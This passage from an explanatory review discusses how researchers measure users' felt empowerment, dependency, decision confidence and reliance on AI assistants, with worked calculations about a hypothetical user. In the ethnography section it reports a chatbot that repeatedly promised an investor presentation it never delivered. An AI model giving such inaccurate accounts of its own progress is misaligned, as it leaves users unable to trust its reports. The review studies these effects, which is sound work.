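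Researchers also measure agency indirectly in the laboratory, using an effect called intentional binding. People tend to perceive the interval between their own action and its effect, such as a key press and a tone, as shorter than it was, and researchers treat this as a sign that they feel in control. The method works for events a fraction of a second apart, so it has no obvious application to a decision that someone discusses with an assistant for three weeks.

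### What breaks when "the AI" goes into the question

The difficulty is clearest in self-efficacy items. Suppose Ruth rates the statement that she can solve hard problems if she tries, on a four-point scale. In January she gives it a 3, thinking of what she can do alone. In June she gives it a 4, but by then she may count asking the assistant as trying, so the two scores may measure different things even though the wording hasn't changed.

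A researcher can make the question clearer by asking it twice, once about problems the respondent tackles with the assistant and once about problems she tackles without it. Ruth might answer 3 to both versions in January, then 4 with the assistant and 2 without it in June. On the original question, she could have answered 2, 3 or 4 in June, depending on how she read it. The gap between the two scores is probably more informative than either score alone, because it shows how much of her felt capability she attributes to the tool.

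Spreitzer's items are hard to adapt to AI use in other ways. "I have a lot of influence in my department" could become "I have a lot of influence over what the AI does", but this measures control of a product rather than power over the respondent's circumstances. The meaning items can hardly be adapted, because it is unclear how using a chatbot could fit someone's values the way a vocation does. In the agency items, a question about authorship of one's actions becomes a question about who wrote a letter. Ruth may feel that she deserves little credit for the wording of a warning to an employee, but have no doubt that giving the warning was her own decision.

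Adding "when I use the AI" to an autonomy item such as "I feel free to choose" narrows the question from life in general to a session with the AI. Glawe and colleagues sort the studies they reviewed using METUX, a framework that separates a person's experience of an interface and a task from a technology's effects on their behaviour and their life as a whole. A chatbot could let its user choose the tone and format of every reply and still take up evenings they meant to spend elsewhere. The reviewed studies mostly concern the interface and the task, and leave longer-term effects largely unexamined.

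### Scales written for generative AI

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, October 2026) avoids these translation problems by using items written about AI from the start. Its survey of 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye includes six items on "cognitive autonomy". Three are about anchoring, or letting the AI's first draft set the direction ("The AI's initial suggestions limit my creativity or originality"). The other three are about reflective transformation, or going beyond that draft ("I often consider multiple different approaches beyond what the AI initially suggests").

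The anchoring and transformation factors correlated at 0.49, although students who anchor more might be expected to transform less. Akgun and Toker suggest that both factors reflect how intensely a student engages with the AI's draft. The correlation could also arise because some students tend to choose high numbers, since agreement raises the score on all six items. One item counts awareness of the AI's influence "even when trying to create something original" towards transformation, but a student who reports this could equally be describing anchoring.

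Adding up the six answers makes little sense, because a high total would mean a lot of anchoring as well as a lot of reworking. Subtracting one subscale from the other is not much better. Each subscale has an internal consistency of about 0.67, and the factor correlation implies a correlation of about 0.33 between the observed scores. The reliability of the difference is then (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.5, so about half of its variation would be noise.

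The survey gives little support for reading anchoring as a loss of autonomy, either. Students reported whether they had thought critically while working on an assignment with AI, and a "yes" counted only if they could name a method they had used. Saying yes correlated at 0.14 with transformation and at 0.10 with anchoring. Both correlations are weak, and the second should be negative if anchoring reflects a loss of autonomy. These items might still help in a study of essay writing, but they are less useful for studying decisions because they presuppose a draft.

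Most other scales for generative AI measure dependency. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a twelve-item scale developed with 526 adults in the UK. Six items measure instrumental dependency, which concerns tasks and decisions ("Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy"), and six measure relationship dependency, which concerns companionship ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). The subscales have internal consistencies of 0.84 and 0.91, respectively. A two-factor model fits clearly better than a one-factor model, although the factors correlate at about 0.71.

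For a study of extended use, the items that Yankouskaya and colleagues dropped are as interesting as the ones they kept. Their initial pool of 26 included eight reverse-worded items, in which agreement meant less dependency. Seven of these failed an early quality check, including items labeled "same performance without" and "equally certain". People who scored high on the rest of the pool didn't consistently give the expected answers to them. Reverse wording may confuse people, or users may not know how they would perform without the tool. Either way, the finished scale no longer includes a direct question about whether people think they would do as well on their own.

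The Generative AI Dependency Scale (Goh and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a clinical measure of addiction. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of instruments for measuring competent AI use, reports that the scale has three factors: preoccupation with the AI, negative consequences of using it, and withdrawal when it is unavailable. Goh and colleagues tested the scale in six studies with 1,333 participants. Its retest reliability is 0.87; no retest figure is available for the four recent trust scales. People with higher scores also did worse on tasks and in critical thinking. This supports the scale's validity, although the association may be partly circular if the items about negative consequences mention poorer work or thinking.

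### Low dependency is not high empowerment

A person can score low on these dependency scales simply by not using AI, so a low score is not a reliable sign of empowerment. Ruth's mother, who has never used a chatbot, would get the lowest possible score on nearly every item of LLM-D12, but she might still feel helpless whenever a letter from the bank arrives.

High scores are also hard to interpret. One item on instrumental dependency is about consulting the AI on decisions that people could make on their own "with some effort". Someone who agrees with it reports both depending on the AI and being able to decide without it. The paper also doesn't seem to settle whether dependency is bad. It defines instrumental dependency as a form of overreliance, but concludes that the scale "does not assume that dependency is inherently negative".

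Their data also suggest that felt empowerment and dependency can rise together. The original pool included an item labelled "empowers_me". In the first factor analysis, its loading (how closely an item follows its factor) was 0.74, higher than that of any of the six instrumental items in the final scale. Yankouskaya and colleagues removed it because it overlapped too much with an item about how much more work people would have without the AI. They also describe feeling "confident, efficient, or empowered" as a normal part of instrumental use. If empowerment and dependency tend to occur in the same people, empowerment is not the absence of dependency, and studies of both need to measure each separately.

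### Do people who feel able turn out to be able?

A person can answer all of these questions honestly and still be wrong about what they can do. The best data on this come from studies of AI literacy (knowledge of how AI works and how to use it), because researchers have measured it both by self-rating and by tests with right and wrong answers.

Verí's September 2026 review combined three studies that measured the same people's literacy by self-rating and by test. The correlation between the two was 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The pooled estimate is 0.055 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.055 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating also does better on the test about 52 times in 100. At the top of the interval, the figure is only 55.

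Poor tests are unlikely to explain why the self-ratings don't match the test scores, because the tests agree with each other. The test in the second study correlated at 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge. Its short form, which the largest study used, correlated at 0.59 with such a test.

The evidence is narrow, though, because all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of one self-rating questionnaire, MAILS. The largest study has 77 per cent of the weight in the pooled estimate, and Verí points out an unexplained error or omission in it. The study reports a p-value of 0.11 for its correlation of 0.05, but a correlation of that size in a sample of 2,131 people should give a p-value of about 0.02. The reported p-value would fit a sample of about 1,000, or a correlation nearer to 0.035. Neither correction would move the pooled estimate far from 0.05. Without this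 study, however, the estimate is 0.107 and the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which includes strong correlations in either direction.

A fourth study, of 288 teachers, reported twelve correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test. They ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, which fits the general picture of a weak link. Some teachers overestimated themselves, some underestimated, and others were about right, so a researcher can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence.

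Knowing about AI is also different from making good decisions. Ruth could fail a quiz on how language models work and still choose the right flour supplier. In a slightly more relevant experiment, 83 people took a knowledge test called GLAT, rated their own skill with ChatGPT and then did a set of tasks. According to Verí, the test predicted their performance better than the self-rating did, and the self-rating added nothing detectable. Participants had AI help during the tasks, so this result doesn't cover how well they perform without it.

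Self-reports do better in at least one case. Lau and colleagues wrote a 13-item scale on how people think when they use AI, including whether they verify its claims. Verí reports that people with higher scores judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. It may be easier to report a habit, such as checking a source, than to rate an untested ability. If so, a questionnaire for extended use should ask Ruth when she last checked a deadline herself rather than how good she thinks she is at spotting errors.

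Changes in people's self-ratings of ability may still track changes in their test scores. Someone who always overrates herself, for example, might notice that she is getting worse. The correlations compare different people at one time, and no study in the review followed the same people's self-ratings and test scores over months.

### Fifty-one daily users

Interviews can show what people mean when they say AI has made them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, published in July 2026, reports a study by researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and the firm Gemic. They studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants used a chatbot every day. They recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Twelve gave a second interview, and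 some brought a friend or relative, whose account the researchers could compare with the participant's.

The most common report was a stronger sense of agency, by which the study means a general feeling of being able to shape one's life. This is broader than the moment-to-moment control that the Sense of Agency Scale measures. The study sorts the reported gains into five kinds:

- instrumental, such as identifying a part for a broken door
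- cognitive, such as organising one's thoughts
- affective, such as understanding one's feelings
- relational, such as handling a difficult conversation
- structural, such as dealing with the institutions that support an autistic child

Structural gains were the rarest. Many participants felt more capable in their own lives but did not feel they could influence the job market, the government or AI itself. A single empowerment score would hide this difference, but Spreitzer's impact items might detect it if someone rewrote them for life outside work.

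Reported gains also mattered more to continued use than reliability did. A business owner whom the study calls Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It kept promising the work but still hadn't delivered it ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she credited it with much larger things, including helping her leave a religious cult, a reason that a trust questionnaire alone would not capture.

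People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent and was juggling several jobs, credited a chatbot with helping her reverse her prediabetes and leave her partner. Isaac, who said his upbringing had already given him a say in his own life, reported no gain. People like Isaac would start near the top of a questionnaire's scale and have little room to rise. People like Angela might have started at an unusually bad moment and improved even without the chatbot. An interview can't separate that improvement from the chatbot's effect, and neither could a before-and-after questionnaire without a comparison group.

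Some gains came with self-doubt. Lila kept asking ChatGPT for new versions of her work emails, lost time, and blamed herself. She had come to believe that "whatever ChatGPT produces is so much better than what I can do". The study links this pattern to low confidence in one's own judgement, and notes that such people may defer too much even while feeling more capable overall. Travis was relieved to have help with data analysis, but caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

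The study warns that some of the gains in these accounts may be illusory, or may consist of confidence without new skills, and that AI could provide short-term boosts while undermining people's ability to act later. This warning is somewhat more credible because the researchers' employer sells a chatbot. The study's design gives further reason for caution, since it recruited daily users and so missed people who had tried AI and given up, and nobody had measured the participants' abilities before they began. Charmaine may be right that AI led to her higher pay, but she was also gaining experience in her job over the same period.

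### Felt autonomy as an end in itself

Felt empowerment arguably matters for its own sake, whatever a test would show. Self-determination theory supports this view, since Glawe and colleagues report that satisfying the need for autonomy predicts well-being across many cultures and settings. On this view, if a user feels freer after five months with an assistant, that counts in the assistant's favour.

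The reply justifies measuring felt empowerment, but not using the result as a substitute for measuring the ability to make decisions unaided. It also leaves open which feelings should count. Valerie, another participant in the ethnography, enjoyed two-hour lunches with colleagues because AI did some of her work, but she also said, "I want to improve myself and not become too reliant." She would say yes if a survey asked whether AI gave her more freedom, but might not if it asked whether she was becoming the person she wanted to be.

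Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, build on this distinction. They separate people's stated long-term preferences from immediate desires that they often regret, and argue that AI products should serve the long-term preferences. Their evidence comes from two studies with a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. In the first, people mainly valued AI for practical purposes, such as completing tasks, finding information and learning, and reported benefits in the same areas. Social and emotional benefits were less common than the ethnography might suggest, perhaps because its participants were selected for having built AI into their daily lives.

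In the second study, people who felt more able to shape the AI's output also felt more in control of the experience and reported larger gains in capability. Control may well help people get more out of an assistant, but control and capability were both self-reported, and optimistic or experienced users would tend to rate both highly. The two projects also share two researchers, Rachel Xu and Beth Goldberg, so their findings that AI makes users feel more capable are not fully independent.

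For a study of extended use, the most valuable idea in this work is to let users set the standard themselves. A researcher could ask a user in January what she wants to be able to do without help by June, then in June ask her whether she can do it and test her on it. Asking in January is important because months of conversation with an assistant might change what she aspires to. If she says in June that she never really cared about doing the work herself, her January answer shows that she once did, though it can't show whether she changed her mind for good reasons.

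## How is confidence in a decision measured, and is it justified?

A general self-rating such as "I can solve hard problems" is difficult to check because it covers so many situations. Confidence in a single decision is easier to check. If Ruth says she is 80 per cent sure which of two flour contracts will cost less over a year, a researcher can calculate the costs and see whether she chose correctly. After enough such decisions, the researcher can also see whether her confidence is justified. This requires questions about the decision itself, and many questions about "confidence" are about something else.

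### Confidence in what?

A researcher could ask Ruth about at least four kinds of confidence:

- in a particular answer: how likely is it that you picked the cheaper contract?
- in herself: how good are you at comparing contracts?
- in the assistant: how likely is its advice on contracts to be right?
- in knowing when to use it: how sure are you that you can tell which questions to take to it?

Only the question about a particular answer measures decision confidence. The question about Ruth's own skill measures her self-efficacy for one kind of task, and the question about the assistant's advice measures a large part of trust. Her answers to the three questions may differ.

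Researchers can test whether confidence in an assistant is justified by giving people a reason to learn how accurate it is. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants made 50 judgements with an AI that reported its confidence, and found out after each one whether they had been right. To do well, they had to work out how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. For one group, the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, so anyone who relied on it more when it reported high confidence would do badly.

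Some researchers confusingly use "decision confidence" to mean confidence in knowing when to use an assistant, which is harder to test. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied whether warnings change how people judge language models as a source of health information. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards about specific risks, with examples of bad answers. Everyone then looked at the same five prepared conversations, on topics such as diabetes and loneliness, and filled in a questionnaire. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.73 among those who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer (d = −0.45). "Decision confidence" hardly differed, at 3.85 and 3.97 respectively.

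The experiment used a single question to measure participants' confidence in "deciding when and whether to use LLMs for health informational needs". Nobody made a health decision, so the flat score doesn't show that the warnings left people just as sure of their health decisions. The score is also hard to interpret because people can feel sure with or without good reason. Someone who has never thought about which questions suit a chatbot may feel as sure as someone who has learned to ask a chatbot about recipes and a pharmacist about pills.

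Zhou and colleagues' data suggest that the second kind of person is common. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, the people who knew least about language models were the most certain about when to rely on them. The knowledge test had only two questions, so this is rough evidence, but it counts against treating a high confidence score as a sign of good judgement.

One way to check this kind of confidence is to compare it with behaviour. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted they would use AI on 33 per cent of tasks, but the actual rate was 47 per cent. On easy versions of the tasks, the predicted rate was 20 per cent and the actual rate 38 per cent, and using AI did not detectably save time or effort. People who misjudge how often they use AI are unlikely to judge well whether they use it at the right times.

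People's ratings of how well they monitor their own thinking are also a poor guide to how well they do it. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* compares such ratings with performance on pattern puzzles and a visual task. The questionnaire was internally consistent (alpha 0.86), but on several measures, people who rated themselves as better monitors were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The other measures were unrelated to the ratings.

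### Is the confidence justified?

Suppose Ruth takes a test of 20 decisions without the assistant in January, and an equally hard one three months later. For each decision, she picks which of two contracts costs less and states the chance that she is right, from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent. She gets 12 right both times.

In January a user is 70 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets 7 right. She is 50 per cent sure of each of another ten and gets 5 right. In April all her ratings are 15 points higher, but she still gets 7 right in the surer group and 5 in the other. Her mean confidence has risen from 60 to 75 per cent.

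| | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 15 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.230 | 0.253 |
| Type 2 AUROC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The simplest of these measures is

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of decisions that are right

Ruth's overconfidence rises from 0 to 15 points. A score of zero can be misleading, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If only 4 of the answers she was 70 per cent sure of and 8 of her guesses had been right in January, her overconfidence would still have been zero.

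The Brier score avoids this by scoring each decision separately:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *c*)²

Here *f* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *c* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Being 70 per cent sure scores 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would score exactly 0.25 without distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones, and by April Ruth's ratings score slightly worse than that. The Brier score also gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly, because a person who believes she has a 60 per cent chance of being right can expect her best score by saying so.

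The score mixes several things together, though. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to measuring people's knowledge of their own thinking, describe a way to split it into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers, so Ruth's is 0.24. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of right answers at that level. It is zero in January and 0.15², or 0.0225, in April. Resolution is how much the share of right answers varies between confidence levels, and it stays at 0.01. If Ruth had improved to 16 right answers out of 20, her outcome variance would have dropped to 0.16. Her Brier score could then have improved even if she knew no better than before which answers to doubt.

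The type 2 AUROC measures whether people know which answers to doubt. The name stands for the area under a "receiver operating characteristic" curve, and "type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own decision and not about the outside world. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

type 2 AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

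Ruth's 12 right and 8 wrong answers make 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. She gave the right answer higher confidence in 35 pairs and rated both answers the same in 46. Counting each tie as half, her AUROC is (35 + 23) / 96, or 0.60. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer got higher confidence than every wrong one. Because Ruth raised all her ratings equally, the ranking of her answers and the AUROC are the same in April.

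On this evidence, Ruth became more confident without her ability improving. But 20 decisions are too few to be sure about one person. A score of 12 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, so even if two scores are identical, the person's ability may have risen or fallen by up to 30 points. With 200 users, the average change would be accurate to within two or three points.

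The assistant may not be the reason for Ruth's growing confidence, either. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 people played a visual judgement game 15 times over eight weeks, without AI. Their confidence rose slightly (p = 0.050), although the software kept their accuracy constant by making the game harder as they improved. Ruth might likewise have become more confident just from taking the test again. To rule this out, a study needs a comparison group that takes both tests but doesn't use an assistant in between.

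### Separating insight from skill

The AUROC depends partly on ability, which is a problem when ability may be changing. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who answers at random. That person is right only by chance, so they cannot know which answers are right, however well they know their own mind. If months with an assistant made Ruth worse at reading contracts, her AUROC would tend to fall even if she knew her own mind as well as before.

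Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person can tell two alternatives apart, relative to the noise in their impressions. Someone with a d′ of 1 gets about 69 per cent right if both alternatives are equally common and they favour neither. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with perfect insight into their own decisions would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If Ruth has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.7, her ratings are only as informative as those of someone with perfect insight and a d′ of 0.7. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, here 0.7, shows how much of the evidence behind her decisions is also reflected in her confidence ratings.

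The ratio corrects fairly well for task difficulty. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large existing datasets. From the hardest tasks to the easiest, type 2 AUROC rose by an effect size (d) of 2.3 and meta-d′ by 2.5, while the ratio fell by only about 0.2.

The ratio takes many decisions to estimate. Rahnev recommends at least 100 per person for studies that compare individuals, and even with 400, the ratio's retest reliability across days was only 0.42. For mean confidence, it was above 0.86 regardless of the number of decisions. His data come from quick two-choice tasks, and a study can't realistically ask people to compare 400 flour contracts. Researchers who follow assistant users can therefore detect a rise in confidence much more easily than a loss of insight, which they can probably detect only as an average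 over many people.

### Does using an assistant make people overconfident?

The best-known experiments compare people's scores with their estimates of those scores. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. On average, they estimated 16.5 but got 13.0 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.5.

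In a second study, with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues added their own group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated right answers | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The people with ChatGPT did better but overestimated themselves by just as much as the people without it. "None the wiser" is a fair summary, since better answers did not bring better self-knowledge. De Jong goes further, writing that language models "made users overconfident about their own accuracy", as does the university's announcement, titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first study gives some support for this stronger claim, because its participants were more biased than those in the earlier study without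 AI, but the second study, which has the better comparison group, does not support it.

The confidence ratings for single answers instead suggest slightly less overconfidence with AI. In the second study, they imply a mean confidence of about 85 out of 100 with ChatGPT, when 67 per cent of answers were right, and about 75 without it, when 49 per cent were right. Overconfidence was therefore about 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without it. These figures are approximate because the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", and a 75 on it need not mean a 75 per cent chance of being right. Fleming and Lau recommend asking for probabilities for this reason.

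The equal AUROCs may be less reassuring than they look, because the AUROC usually rises as people do better at a task, so the ChatGPT group's should perhaps have been higher. Many participants simply pasted in the problem and accepted the answer, which would have given them little basis for judging which answers to doubt.

These estimates mostly concern the joint performance of person and machine. The first study also asked people how many problems they could solve alone, and the average estimate was 11.6 both before and after the session. They ranked ChatGPT's reasoning above that of 70 per cent of AI systems beforehand and 76 per cent afterwards. The session, which lasted about 40 minutes, seems to have raised their confidence in the assistant but not in themselves.

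People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI also overestimated their scores more, with correlations of about 0.2 in both studies. In Zhou and colleagues' work, by contrast, the least knowledgeable participants were the most confident. These findings could both be true, because Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested it. Self-rated and tested knowledge are almost unrelated in the studies that Verí combined.

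Other experiments disagree about the direction of the effect. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people who made diagnostic decisions without help were the best calibrated. Those who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, while those who also relied on the AI to remember the facts became underconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence that the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. If this finding holds, how confident an assistant sounds could matter as much as what people hand over to it.

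People may not notice when using AI affects what they can do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. They did better than a group without AI during practice but worse in the unaided exam that followed, and they did not recognise the decline.

The evidence is too mixed to say that short-term use of an assistant reliably makes people more overconfident. Months of use could have a different effect. Ruth may become more confident as she gets used to having neat reasons for everything, or less confident each time she catches a mistake. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, as de Jong points out, so they cannot show which happens. Longer studies could follow *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) in using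 separate questions for whether people think a solution is correct and whether they could prove it.

### Decisions with no right answer

None of these formulas can be applied to whether Ruth's mother should move in, because there is no share of right answers to compare with Ruth's confidence. Health researchers have long had the same problem. Two treatments may offer similar survival but different side effects, so the better choice depends on what the patient cares about. These researchers ask how the patient feels about making the choice instead of checking whether it was correct.

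Annette O'Connor's Decisional Conflict Scale (1995) is the standard questionnaire for measuring confidence in a decision. Its 16 statements cover whether people feel sure, informed, clear about what matters to them, supported by others, and satisfied with the choice. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and the researcher multiplies the average by 25 to get a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more conflict. O'Connor reported a retest reliability of 0.81. Her manual associates scores below 25 with acting on a decision and scores above 37.5 with putting it off.

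Suppose Ruth's answers average 1.8 when she first asks the assistant about her mother, which gives a score of 45. After three weeks of conversations they average 0.8, a score of 20. She may have found out what home care costs and realised that her mother's independence matters more to her than her own peace of mind. Or she may have stopped looking for alternatives after the assistant recommended something on the first evening and gave tidy reasons for it. Either way, she would agree that she feels informed and knows what matters to her. The scale has an item about pressure from others, but she may not think of a chatbot as a source of pressure.

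Low conflict can therefore mean either that a person is clear about the choice or that they deferred to the assistant without examining its advice. High conflict is not always bad. If the assistant mentioned an option that Ruth had overlooked, she might feel more torn but make a better choice.

To tell clarity from deference, a researcher needs evidence from outside the scale. Before Ruth consults the assistant, she could write down what matters most to her and which way she leans. Afterwards, without looking at the conversation, she could explain her choice, give the best argument against it, and say what would change her mind. If she cannot do this, or if her reasons closely match the assistant's and have little to do with what she wrote earlier, deference is the more likely explanation. Health researchers take a similar approach to screening tests: Theresa Marteau and others proposed in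 2001 that a choice is informed only if the person knows the relevant facts and acts in line with their own attitude, and they measure both.

The Decision Regret Scale (2003), by Jamie Brehaut and others, measures regret about a choice after people have lived with it. It has five statements, such as that the decision was wise or that it did a lot of harm, and its scores also run from 0 to 100. Regret can reveal a problem that a low conflict score missed, for example if Ruth felt certain in March but wished in August that she had chosen differently. But regret depends partly on luck, and it can be low because people tend to make peace with choices they cannot undo or because they never learned about a better option.

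O'Connor's 11-item Decision Self-Efficacy Scale measures whether people feel able to get the facts, ask questions, resist unwanted pressure and ask for more time when making a decision. This confidence in the process of choosing is closer to what extended use of an assistant might change. As with general self-efficacy, researchers should collect answers both with and without the assistant.

All three scales have a further problem in a study that lasts for months. Conflict and regret scores each refer to one decision, and Ruth will face different decisions in June than in January. If she was choosing a care arrangement in January and an oven in June, her conflict score would fall regardless of how the assistant had affected her. A researcher could reduce this problem by also giving her invented dilemmas of similar difficulty each time, such as whether a friend should lend money to a brother,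 and asking her to work through them alone.

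## How can reliance on an assistant be measured from behaviour?

Questionnaires depend on users noticing how much they deferred to the assistant. Researchers can instead record what users do with its advice, but to know how much the advice mattered, they also need to know what users would have done without it.

### Answer, advice, answer again

The standard procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, comes from research on how people use each other's advice. A participant answers a question alone, often rating her confidence, then sees the advice and either keeps or changes her answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which collected an answer before showing the advice.

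In a typical experiment, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. After each judgement, participants saw a program's classification of the review and could revise their answer. They earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. It overstates the influence of the advice, because people have often chosen the same answer before they see it. The switch rate counts only answers that people change to match the advice, but papers define it differently. Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe it as a share of the decisions in which the first answer differed from the advice. If Ruth makes 100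 decisions, disagrees with the assistant at first in 40 and switches in 30, her switch rate is 30 per cent by the first definition and 75 per cent by the second. The second is more informative because it leaves out the 60 decisions in which she already agreed with the assistant and so couldn't switch.

Some people would change their answer even without advice, because they were guessing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, allow for this by assuming that someone with confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, switches by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which falls from one half for a person with no idea to zero for a person who is certain. Having a comparison group answer every question twice without advice would be a more direct check.

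For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Ruth expects to sell 40 loaves on Saturday, the assistant forecasts 60, and she bakes 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way to the forecast. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined if her estimate equals the forecast, and erratic if the two are close. An average weight of 0.5 can describe a user who always meets the assistant halfway, or one who accepts half of its forecasts outright and ignores the rest.

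Neither measure shows whether moving was wise. If Ruth sells 58 loaves on Saturday, the assistant helped her, but if she sells 42, she would have done better to ignore it.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

To judge whether reliance is appropriate, Schemmer and colleagues look only at decisions in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. They calculate two shares:

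relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong

Suppose Ruth makes 100 choices between two contracts, with these results:

| Ruth's first answer | Advice | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
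| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. She usually accepts the assistant's correct advice when her own answer is wrong, but she also usually gives up a correct answer when the assistant's advice is wrong.

Ruth's agreement rate does not show this weakness. Her final answer matches the advice in 90 of the 100 cases, and she gets 78 right. A user who switched in all 30 cases of helpful advice and held firm in all 10 cases of harmful advice would also agree 90 times, but would have a relative self-reliance of 1 and get 90 right. A user who switched in only 20 of the 30 helpful cases and gave way in all 10 harmful ones would agree 90 times too, with a relative self-reliance of 0 and 70 right answers.

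Ruth alone would have got 60 right, so the assistant clearly helps her. But the assistant was right 80 times, so she would have done slightly better by accepting all its advice. She got four decisions right by rejecting bad advice and six wrong by rejecting good advice. Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard: reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Ruth doesn't meet it, because the assistant alone would have done better than the two did together.

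The two measures need to be read together, because a stubborn person will score well on self-reliance without any insight. Someone who switches in 30 per cent of disagreements at random has a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.70. The two add up to 1 for anyone who ignores the quality of the advice, so a total above 1, such as Ruth's 1.20, is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad.

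In the hotel experiment, participants who saw only the program's verdict had a relative self-reliance of 0.72, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was 0.30, so the two scores add up to 1.02. They kept their first answer about 70 per cent of the time whether it was right or wrong, which looks more like stubbornness. Many of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, since they got only about 55 per cent right on their own. A second group also saw which words had most influenced the verdict. Their scores were 0.39 and 0.69, for a total of 1.08, so the highlighting may have helped them a little.

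Other experiments with explanations also show why one overall figure is not enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data, adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7 per cent of cases) than without them (40.0 per cent). The explanations may have made people follow more advice, whether right or wrong, which raises overall appropriate reliance when most of the advice is right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so an average of the two would have shown little change, though the margins of error were wide for both measures.

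### When the assistant is rarely wrong

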